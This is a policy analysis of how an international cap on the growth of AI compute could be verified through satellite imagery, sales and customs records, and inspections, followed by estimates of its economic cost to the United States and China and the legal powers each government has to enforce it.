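Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a building, so researchers estimate their number by dividing the building's power by the power each chip needs. Including its share of the servers and network, each chip needs about 1.74 times its rated power. At that rate, 100 megawatts would run about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each.

Knowing which chips a site holds is the harder problem. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment at Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, and almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. An observer who measured a building's power exactly but guessed the wrong chip could therefore misjudge its compute by a factor of 2.5. When a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI assumes a site holds the chips its owner was acquiring one quarter earlier. Some buildings also lack the usual external signs. A standard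 Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

Electricity records can narrow the range. When the analyst for the Federation of American Scientists studied Colossus, the local utility had published the capacity of one large substation, about 150 megawatts. A newer substation looked roughly the same size, so the analyst estimated the same capacity, which matched the utility's plans. Some companies also report their own power use, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have done so over several years.

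A foreign government would usually need the utility's cooperation to see such records, and it could still mistake a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data center, since both draw power steadily day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

### Following the chips from the factory

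Sales records give a second estimate that doesn't depend on finding buildings. Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips have been sold. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. It is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes its revenue from AI chips and has disclosed shipments directly, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the compute of Google's in-house chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

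Researchers can check these numbers against the supply of parts. For a separate project on chip components, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many silicon wafers the company processed. It also estimates the supply of specialised memory and of the packaging that joins memory to processors, and compares each with what the recorded chips would have used. The comparison gives a ceiling, because a country cannot install more chips than the world's factories had the parts to make. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the memory, which makes its production easier to monitor.

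Chinese production is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs that year. The figures don't cover exactly the same thing, but they can't both be close to the truth.

Customs records show where chips go, and mismatches between two countries' records can reveal diversion. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

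Chips are also sold before they are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customers, which may be companies that assemble servers. Installation can take weeks or months more. Sales records therefore suit a cap on chips owned, but a cap on chips switched on would need other evidence, such as images of working cooling equipment.

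### Why growth is easier to measure than stock

A growth cap is easier for a rival to check than a stock declaration in one respect, because large additions take time to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. At Horinger, 20 months passed between land clearing and the first working AI building. A rival can therefore see much of next year's growth while it is still under construction.

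Some errors also cancel when the rival compares two years. Suppose it finds only 60% of a country's chips each year, and the stock grows from 10 million H100-equivalents to 15 million. The rival counts 6 million and then 9 million. Both totals are 40% too low, but the measured growth of 50% is correct.

However, the rival has to keep finding the same share of the compute. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, compared with 46% in December. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that an earlier version covered 15% of the world's chips. An analyst who only added up the compute at known sites would have mistaken better coverage for faster building.

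Other errors vary from year to year and do not cancel. Suppose the cap allows 50% growth, and the rival wants to know whether the country's stock is doubling instead. It estimates the stock once a year, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 20%. To measure growth, it divides the latest estimate by the first one, so the ratio contains both errors:

√(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.28

A country that doubled its stock in a year would end the year with 1.33 times as much compute as one that kept the cap (2 divided by 1.5). On a logarithmic scale, where percentage errors are easiest to compare, this gap is ln(1.33), or 0.29. The error is 0.28, so the gap is about one standard error, or one sigma. After two years, the stock would have grown fourfold without the cap and 2.25-fold with it. The gap would then be 0.58 and the error still 0.28, a difference of about two sigma.

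A one-sigma difference is weak evidence. Suppose the rival sets a threshold halfway between the two growth rates on the same scale and accuses the country whenever the estimated growth rate exceeds it. After one year, the rival would wrongly accuse an honest country 31% of the time and miss a violation equally often. The table shows how this chance changes with time and with the error in each estimate.

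| Standard error of each yearly estimate | Wrong after one year | Wrong after two years | Wrong after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 31% | 15% | 6% |
| 30% | 37% | 25% | 15% |

Epoch AI's sales estimates fall within this range. A 90% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 in either direction corresponds to a standard error of about 25%, and the narrower interval for Google's chips corresponds to about 11%.

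The rival could improve on these odds. Much of the error in a yearly estimate comes from methods the rival will reuse the next year, such as a rule for converting power into chips. If three-quarters of the variance were common to both years, the error in the growth ratio would halve, and the rival would have two-sigma evidence after one year instead of two. Combining four independent estimates, each with a 20% error, would do the same. But independent estimates are hard to find. Epoch AI uses its ownership figures to guess which chips are in a building, so a mistake in the sales data would also affect the estimates made from satellite images.

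A rival can cover two years by comparing last year's stock of compute with the stock it expects next year from buildings already under construction. The forecast adds errors, because plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

### Hidden chips and small sites

This arithmetic covers only honest mistakes, but a state that broke the cap on purpose would try to reduce the share of its chips that the rival could see. If the country with 10 million H100-equivalents doubled its stock and hid 5 million, the rival would measure exactly 50% growth, and averaging would not reveal the violation.

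A country with that much compute would have to hide five million H100-equivalents, more than three times the compute at Colossus 2. At OpenAI's 900 per megawatt, they would need about 5.6 gigawatts, half the peak demand of New York City. A country with less compute would have less to hide. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had very roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would have to hide about a million to double its stock while appearing to grow by 50%.

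Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outside observers can find most facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if they are not deliberately concealed. One estimate puts the number of data centers this large at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine individually. At 1 megawatt, a data center's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. The main evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is an automated classifier of satellite images, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

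They could not rule out that a state trying to hide its sites would have undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. One such site would matter little to a growth cap, since 100,000 is 1% of a stock of 10 million and about 5% of China's, but many together would matter more. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

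US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the compute of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has publicly proved where they went, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China. The chips were missing from the company's own sites, so satellite images could not have located them. The discrepancy appeared only because someone counted the equipment and compared the total with import records.

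Megaspeed and one criminal case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro account for about nine-tenths of the compute in all publicly alleged diversions through 2025. A single undiscovered scheme of similar size would therefore change the total considerably. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, which is the main reason its estimate of smuggling spans such a wide range. A rival that missed the smuggling would also misjudge how fast compute grew, because smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025 in Epoch AI's central estimates.

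### Could two countries find almost every chip?

Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China declare their compute and admit inspectors, depends on finding nearly all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and the rest would be traced through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites open to the other's auditors, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

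The plan assumes that each country hides the missing 1.5% and uses it for a secret military project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The two countries aim to finish the dangerous work together before then.

On a rough check, the decade seems to depend heavily on whose compute the 1.5% is a share of. In the earlier worked example, a lab whose compute had stopped growing needed 17.3 months to make a decisive advance. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so a secret project with 1.5% of that lab's compute would have 12% of its capacity and need almost 12 years. But a country may have ten times as much compute as its leading lab uses for research, so 1.5% of the country's compute would be 15% of the lab's, and the project would need less than four years. If better algorithms also made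 the hidden chips three times as productive every year, the project with 1.5% of the lab's compute would need less than four years, and the one with 15% would need about two.

The plan's use of customer records is also open to challenge. The records are good evidence for chips that companies sold openly, but smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's compute, and a seller's records would lead only to the first buyer. Locating 98.5% of China's chips would therefore require Beijing to declare the smuggled ones, or auditors to find them in large data centers. Like Barnett, the blog post predicts that such agreements will fail once small machines can train a dangerous AI.

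A growth cap could work despite more hidden chips than Plan A could. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, a hidden reserve could not grow, so it would become a smaller share of the stock each year. If a country's declared compute grew by 50% a year, a reserve equal to 10% of the declared stock would shrink to 4.4% of it after two years. The reserve would still be a danger in a breakout, but it would not let the country exceed the agreed growth rate.

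### Inspectors who count

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. One reason is that advances in distributed training let several smaller sites train one model together, so finding the largest buildings is no longer enough. Chip production is also easier to monitor because there are few chip factories, whereas a data center could be hidden in many places.

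The simplest proposed method could begin immediately. Each country would declare its chips, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. A later method would estimate each chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. This requires new or modified chips, and it would fail if someone extracted the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity, because another device could then reply in its place.

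Inspection would remove much of the uncertainty in the growth example. If inspectors counted declared chips to within 2%, the error in the growth ratio would be about 3%, and one year would be enough to tell 50% growth from 100%. Inspectors at declared sites would still not see undeclared chips. For these, Scher and Thiergart suggest whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which states have used in earlier agreements.

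Counting chips is much easier than checking what they do. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about the calculations run in data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. A growth cap could start before then, unless it exempted chips that serve customers, because inspectors would then have to check how chips were being used.

### What openness costs

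The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection is often unworkable because the openness needed to show that each side is complying can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, states keep arming even when both would prefer a limit. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had reason to fear that UN weapons inspectors would help its enemies, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

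Compute inspections could expose similar secrets. A list of data centers would help an enemy choose targets for attack or sabotage. Inspectors inside a data center might learn how its operators protect models from theft. China would have another worry, since an honest count would reveal how many smuggled chips it had and might help Washington find the suppliers. If the public estimates are right, the count would also show how far behind China was.

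Gan's model of a pause leaves out the security that governments lose by admitting inspectors. Suppose this loss is 0.5 for each government, so that it will spend at most 1.0 on monitoring instead of 1.5. If the cost of monitoring is proportional to its frequency, inspectors would discover a breakout after 27 months on average instead of 18. The shortest response window that an agreement could survive would rise from 6.9 months to 10.4. In Gan's main example, the follower's window would shrink to this minimum within the first six months of the pause, instead of in month 18.9.

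Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They mainly propose technical solutions. Inspectors could use equipment that confirms a particular fact about a computation without revealing anything else, and the two sides could run sensitive checks in a data center that both had examined. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks built into chips might reveal only each chip's general location.

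Inspectors need very little information to check a growth cap. They can count crates arriving at a site and watch the exits without seeing any model or data. Their visits would not reveal where the largest sites are, because researchers have already published those locations with satellite photographs. Public evidence could also reduce the number of visits, because inspectors could concentrate on sites where images, sales records and declarations disagree.

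These replies are weakest for compute that armies and intelligence agencies operate themselves. They would resist even a count, since the number of chips at a secret site might indicate its purpose. Leaving those sites out of the count would let each country exceed the cap by putting chips there. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which is easier for new buildings than for chips already installed. A government that would not move those chips could declare their total without letting its rival inspect them, and the rival would have to decide how many more to assume.

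## What would a cap cost a country that wants a commercial AI industry?

For a country whose companies sell AI, the main cost of a growth cap would be lost business. In the signaling model, this cost is *V*, and a peaceful state adopts a cap only if reassuring its rival is worth more than *V*. No standard estimate of *V* exists, but company accounts, compute contracts and a few economic models provide enough information for a rough one.

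### How much companies are spending

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or 2% of US GDP. Forecasts have risen since. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a forecast of up to $828 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the AI developer xAI). The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

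These totals include spending that a cap would not limit. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But the totals also leave out some AI infrastructure, because companies increasingly lease data centers instead of building them.

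Companies have already promised much of their future spending. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), puts the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, some of it spread over decades. Meta's share is over $800 billion, slightly less than half of it for data-center leases that have not yet begun. A cap that took effect quickly could force companies to break such contracts or pay rent on buildings they could not fill.

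Chinese spending is smaller and harder to compare. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, plus a support package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. Together these come to less than the $220 billion Amazon expects to invest in 2026, but they are mostly state support, and company spending is additional. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

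### How much of US growth depends on AI investment?

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. According to Gizmodo, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. The chief economist of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth over the whole year.

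Imports explain much of the disagreement. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports. Without subtracting imports, James Knightley of the bank ING finds that technology investment accounted for about half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Soto and colleagues do subtract them, and find that AI added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after a deduction of 0.45 points for computer imports, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

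BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts annualised third-quarter growth at 4.3%. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI investment added. A cap that stopped companies from ordering servers would therefore reduce American output by much less than the value of the orders.

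A cap could still leave a larger gap in the economy if nothing replaced AI investment. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics found that other equipment investment was already shrinking (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is partly responsible for weak investment elsewhere, because data centers compete with other projects for construction workers and chips (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). The price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% over the same months as data centers squeezed it out, according to Rainey (2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Under a cap, some of these workers and materials would return to other uses, though probably not at once.

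### Who would bear the costs?

Suppliers would lose orders first. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's capital cost, according to Bank of America research cited in the Carnegie paper, or nearer 70%, according to Epoch AI. For each gigawatt not built, builders, electricians and makers of power and cooling equipment would lose roughly $10–16 billion of work, most of it done in the host country. Foreign factories and American chip designers such as Nvidia would bear the rest of the loss.

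Cloud companies and AI developers would lose sales. Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data-center leases and is pressing its partners to finish the data centers sooner. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* attributes the hurry to the profit each additional server could bring. A developer that could not get more chips would have to raise prices, turn customers away or take compute from its own research.

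A cap would slow AI adoption by businesses elsewhere in the economy, but the size of this cost is less certain than the size of the others. Soto and colleagues note that AI consistently speeds up individual tasks in experiments, but they see no clear improvement in productivity across the economy. Surveys suggest that most firms still use AI lightly. Productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies appeared years after the investment, so a long cap could delay benefits that current statistics do not show.

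A cap would push some data centers abroad, along with their construction jobs and tax revenue. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare the value of an identical data center in ten countries. The United States ranks second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay in American projects would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. If the cap also counted chips that American companies own abroad, those companies could not avoid it by building abroad, but their foreign competitors could still build in these countries and take their customers.

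Shareholders might lose the most, and quickly. On 30 October 2026, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stopped growing in real terms in 2026, consumers would spend less and GDP growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 in the second half of the year would be enough to cause this.

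The effect of a cap on share prices is less clear. Four of the five largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more cash than their operations brought in. A cap would let them keep more of their cash, so their shares could rise even as those of Nvidia and other suppliers fell.

### An estimate for a mild and a severe cap

A rough estimate starts with the data centers that companies would build without a cap. According to a report by the investment bank Jefferies, cited in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), analysts expect Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to invest $1.04 trillion in 2027. If $800 billion of this went into American AI data centers, it would buy 16 gigawatts at Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt.

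Suppose also that without a cap, American compute would grow 2.6-fold in the year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the world. The 16 gigawatts of new chips would then add 160% to existing compute, so the chips already running provide as much compute as 10 gigawatts of new ones. A mild cap that let compute double would allow 10 gigawatts of new capacity and prevent 6. A severe cap of 50% growth would allow 5 gigawatts and prevent 11.

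In the Carnegie model, a new 100-megawatt data center earns an estimated $200 million a month, or slightly less, which is about $24 billion a year per gigawatt. A company that does not build loses this revenue but avoids the cost of owning and running the site. Epoch AI estimates that cost at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, including the price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives.

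Scarcity would also raise the rent on the remaining capacity. No good measure of this effect exists, so the example assumes that rents rise by half a percent for each 1% shortfall in capacity. Under the mild cap, the country would have the equivalent of 20 gigawatts of new chips instead of 26, and rents would rise about 12%. Under the severe cap, it would have 15 gigawatts, and rents would rise about 21%. The table shows how one year's missing construction would affect a full year of operation.

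| | Mild cap (compute doubles) | Severe cap (compute grows 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity not built | 6 GW | 11 GW |
| Revenue lost | $144 billion | $264 billion |
| Yearly costs avoided | $51 billion | $94 billion |
| Loss if rents do not change | $93 billion | $170 billion |
| Extra rent from remaining capacity | $55 billion | $76 billion |
| Net loss to data-center owners | $38 billion | $94 billion |

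The owners' customers pay the extra rent, so it reduces the owners' loss but not the country's if the customers are American. If they all were, owners and customers together would lose about $100 billion a year under the mild cap and $200 billion under the severe one, or about 0.3% and 0.6% of GDP. Some customers are foreign, and they would bear part of this loss.

If rents rose by 1% for each 1% of missing capacity, data-center owners would gain $18 billion from the mild cap and lose $18 billion from the severe one. Companies that already own many chips might therefore object to a mild cap less than start-ups that rent them would.

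The most important assumption is the annual revenue per gigawatt. Huang used $40 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found that buyers pay this much only in three-to-six-month contracts. By its calculation, five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 billion and $18.7 billion. The next table leaves rents unchanged and varies only this assumption.

| Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Loss under the mild cap | Loss under the severe cap |
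|---|---|---|
| $9.7 billion (lowest five-year contract) | $7 billion | $13 billion |
| $18.7 billion (highest five-year contract) | $61 billion | $112 billion |
| $24 billion (Carnegie model) | $93 billion | $170 billion |
| $40 billion (Huang) | $189 billion | $346 billion |

The revenue assumption changes the estimated cost of a cap about 26-fold, while moving from the mild cap to the severe one less than doubles it. The chips' lifespan matters less. If they lasted three years, a gigawatt would cost about $13 billion a year to own and run, and the severe cap would cost $121 billion at Carnegie's revenue figure. If they lasted seven, the severe cap would cost about $187 billion.

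Five-year prices are probably the better guide to the cost of a cap that lasts for years. Customers who pay two to four times as much for a few months of compute seem to expect the shortage to ease. But a cap could prolong the shortage and pull long-term prices up towards the short-term ones. If a lack of chips would have kept companies from building the missing gigawatts anyway, the cap would cost almost nothing, so it would fail as a signal.

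The losses grow if the cap continues. After two years, uncapped compute would be 6.8 times its starting level, compared with 4 times under the mild cap and 2.25 times under the severe one. Measured by the power the first year's new chips would need to supply the missing compute, the shortfall would grow from 6 to 28 gigawatts under the mild cap and from 11 to 45 under the severe one.

But multiplying those gigawatts by $24 billion could overstate the loss, because demand might not keep up. At that rate, the first year's 26 gigawatts alone would have to earn $624 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of just over $100 billion in the summer of 2026, according to figures in 龙玥's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Data centers also earn money from advertising and ordinary cloud services, but customers would still have to buy far more AI than they do now.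 Otherwise, part of the loss in the tables would be money that companies would not have earned even without a cap.

### Could slowing down save money?

The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the gigawatts of data centers each may add. It claims that every AI company would benefit, because none can slow its spending alone without losing ground, and a shared limit would let revenue catch up with investment. According to the post, stock prices would fall, but a managed fall now would be better than a crash after companies had borrowed more.

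There is evidence that companies are overextending themselves. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Jefferies notes that lenders have begun charging companies more for credit risk, and its strategist Christopher Wood thinks AI spending may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

Compute appears to be in short supply for now. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies are looking for sites of only 20–30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects are late. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. The shortage could still turn into a glut, since data centers ordered now will open in a couple of years. A cap would help if it stopped projects that would have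 failed, but a uniform percentage limit would stop good projects along with bad ones.

Lenders and investors can also slow a wasteful build-out without government action. The argument for a cap is stronger if companies are spending because they fear their competitors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not wait. A cap that also bound Amazon's competitors would remove some of that pressure. But not every company would benefit. A company with spare chips would gain from higher rents, while one like Anthropic, which depends on capacity that others have yet to finish, would lose.

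Another claimed benefit of a cap is cheaper electricity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double current American power prices to open a data center a year earlier. Data centers can therefore outbid most other users when supply is short. The 11 gigawatts that the severe cap would prevent are less than 1% of US generating capacity, but more than a fifth of the steady supply the country added between 2000 and 2023, by one estimate. The effect on bills would depend heavily on the region. About 30% of planned American data centers are expected to generate some power on site, and stopping those would free up gas turbines more than grid capacity.

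Households could get much of this relief without a cap. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centers cut their use of grid power 1% of the time, the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of them. Industry insiders told the Carnegie researchers that two-thirds of requests for data-center power disappear when developers have to pay a fee. Screening out these requests would mean building fewer power lines for demand that never arrives.

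The benefit of giving revenue time to catch up depends on why it is behind. Continuations argues that businesses are years away from using what current models can do, and the shallow adoption found by Soto and colleagues supports this. More time would help them reorganise their work. Meta expects to make its Muse AI models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, so waiting could also make existing services profitable. But where companies already sell all their capacity, a cap would hold back revenue as well as spending. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, which it could hardly do with little new capacity.

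### Carnegie's case for building faster

*The Compute Coalition* argues on economic and geopolitical grounds that democracies should remove the obstacles that slow their data centers. The economic argument comes from a model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center over twelve years. The model assumes that the owner rents out each chip for about $10 an hour at first, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. It also assumes equal revenue in every country and discounts future income by about 6% a year after inflation.

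Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that a one-year delay reduces the value of an American data center by $543 million, or about 5.5%. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks reduces it by $338 million. They recommend speeding up permits and grid connections instead of spending public money on subsidies. They caution that their model uses mostly public data and that its trends are more reliable than any single figure.

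Hosting compute also matters geopolitically, because host countries can tax it, regulate it and decide who may use it. The researchers fear that authoritarian states would use a lead in AI for repression and military dominance. They also argue that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They reject a proposed American moratorium on data centers because they think it would give up the benefits of AI and leave AI development to authoritarian competitors.

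The strongest reply is that, by the paper's own results, a year's delay costs only 5.5% of a data center's value, because most of the revenue and costs arrive later. On the Carnegie figures, delaying 6 gigawatts by a year would lose about $33 billion, and delaying 11 gigawatts would lose about $60 billion. These one-time losses are about a third of the yearly losses in the first table before rents rise. In the model, only one data center is delayed while its competitors keep building. If a cap slowed them all, higher rents would offset part of the loss.

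A temporary cap would not quickly give China the lead either. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If American compute grew by 50% a year and China's grew 2.6-fold a year, China would need about three and a half years to catch up. If American compute doubled each year instead, China would need more than seven. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves expect Chinese factories to make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, so China may not achieve even 2.6-fold growth.

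The paper also calls for a shift in relative progress, not a faster build-out overall. A cap that China matched would slow both countries without changing the American lead. The dispute is then about whether that lead makes the world safer. It may give American developers time to be careful, but a Chinese government would fear it and could race harder in response. The Carnegie argument is strongest against a unilateral cap with no end date, because China could eventually catch up while the cap was still holding American companies back.

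### How the burden would differ between countries

The United States would bear the largest cost, because it hosts most of the world's AI compute. It could also pass more of the cost on to foreign customers, who rent American chips and would pay higher prices. But the losses would be concentrated in a few very large companies whose shares many households own, which would be a danger for an American government.

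The same rule would cost China much less money. China has about a seventh of American compute, so if its data centers earned as much per unit of compute as American ones, it would lose about $24 billion a year under the severe cap. That is about 0.1% of its GDP, compared with 0.5% for the United States on the same calculation, before rents rise. The loss could be smaller, because many Chinese data centers are partly idle and operators could make better use of their existing chips. China would also gain little from cheaper electricity, because it already has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly produce.

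For China, the main harm would be strategic. Capping both countries at the same percentage growth would preserve the American lead, and slower growth in demand for chips could hurt the domestic chipmakers that Beijing has spent more than a decade supporting. Continuations suggests that China would use the time to build up domestic demand and rely less on exports, but it does not explain how fewer data centers would make Chinese households spend more. Chinese leaders might therefore reject the cap as a promise to remain behind, even if they thought it would do little harm to their economy.

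A state that mostly rents compute would give up almost nothing by capping the growth of its domestic compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no large AI clusters publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. A promise by one of these countries to build slowly would therefore reveal little about its intentions.

An American cap would still raise costs for such a country. If its companies rented $10 billion of compute a year and prices rose by the 21% assumed under the severe cap, they would have to spend $2.1 billion more a year or use less AI. A country with fast permits and available power could recover some of this cost by hosting data centers that companies would otherwise have built in the United States, if the American cap did not count them.

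## Could a government hold private companies to a cap?

In the United States, a growth cap would mostly bind private companies, which would stand to lose money and so have reason to fight it in court, lobby against it or look for ways around it. A government that promised a rival a cap would need the legal power to impose it on companies that had not agreed to it.

### Powers over private builders

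The table compares six powers that a government could use to slow construction.

| Power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Cities, counties and states decide, except on federal land | The state owns urban land, and planning agencies review the energy use of large projects |
| Grid connection | State regulators oversee most utilities, many of them private | State-owned companies run almost the whole grid |
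| Chip imports | The president can restrict imports that threaten national security | Regulators and customs can stop shipments, sometimes without a published rule |
| Chip allocation | The president can direct scarce goods to defense needs | Agencies can tell companies which chips to buy |
| Taxes | Congress sets federal taxes, and states grant many data-center tax breaks | Beijing sets taxes, and local governments offer subsidies |
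| State ownership | Rare, though Washington bought about a tenth of Intel in 2025 | State companies own the main telecom networks and many data centers |

To limit installed compute, a government would need power over the chips themselves. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the US government could in principle stop them at the border. It would probably rely on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. The president would have to argue that importing too many AI chips endangered the country, even though American policy has treated them as a source of strength. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce goods for defense, but withholding chips from everyone to keep a promise to China would be a new use of it.

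American courts have stopped presidents who exceeded their powers over industry. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had needed authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. A cap that cost $100 billion a year would surely be such a decision. A president could announce a growth cap alone but probably could not enforce it for long without a new law.

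Congress could tax new data centers instead, but a tax would raise the cost of building without fixing how much gets built. Based on the revenue and cost figures used earlier, the tax would have to be about $15.5 billion a year per new gigawatt to stop companies from building. At the highest five-year contract price, about $10 billion would be enough. If demand rose, the same tax would allow more growth, and a rival would have no fixed number to check.

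Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles. Chinese courts do not hear direct lawsuits against government orders that apply generally, so a company could not ask a judge to strike down a cap. In 2021 the government told steelmakers, many of them private, to produce no more than they had in 2020. Output had risen almost 12% in the first half of the year, but the mills then cut production so much that the annual total fell by 3%.

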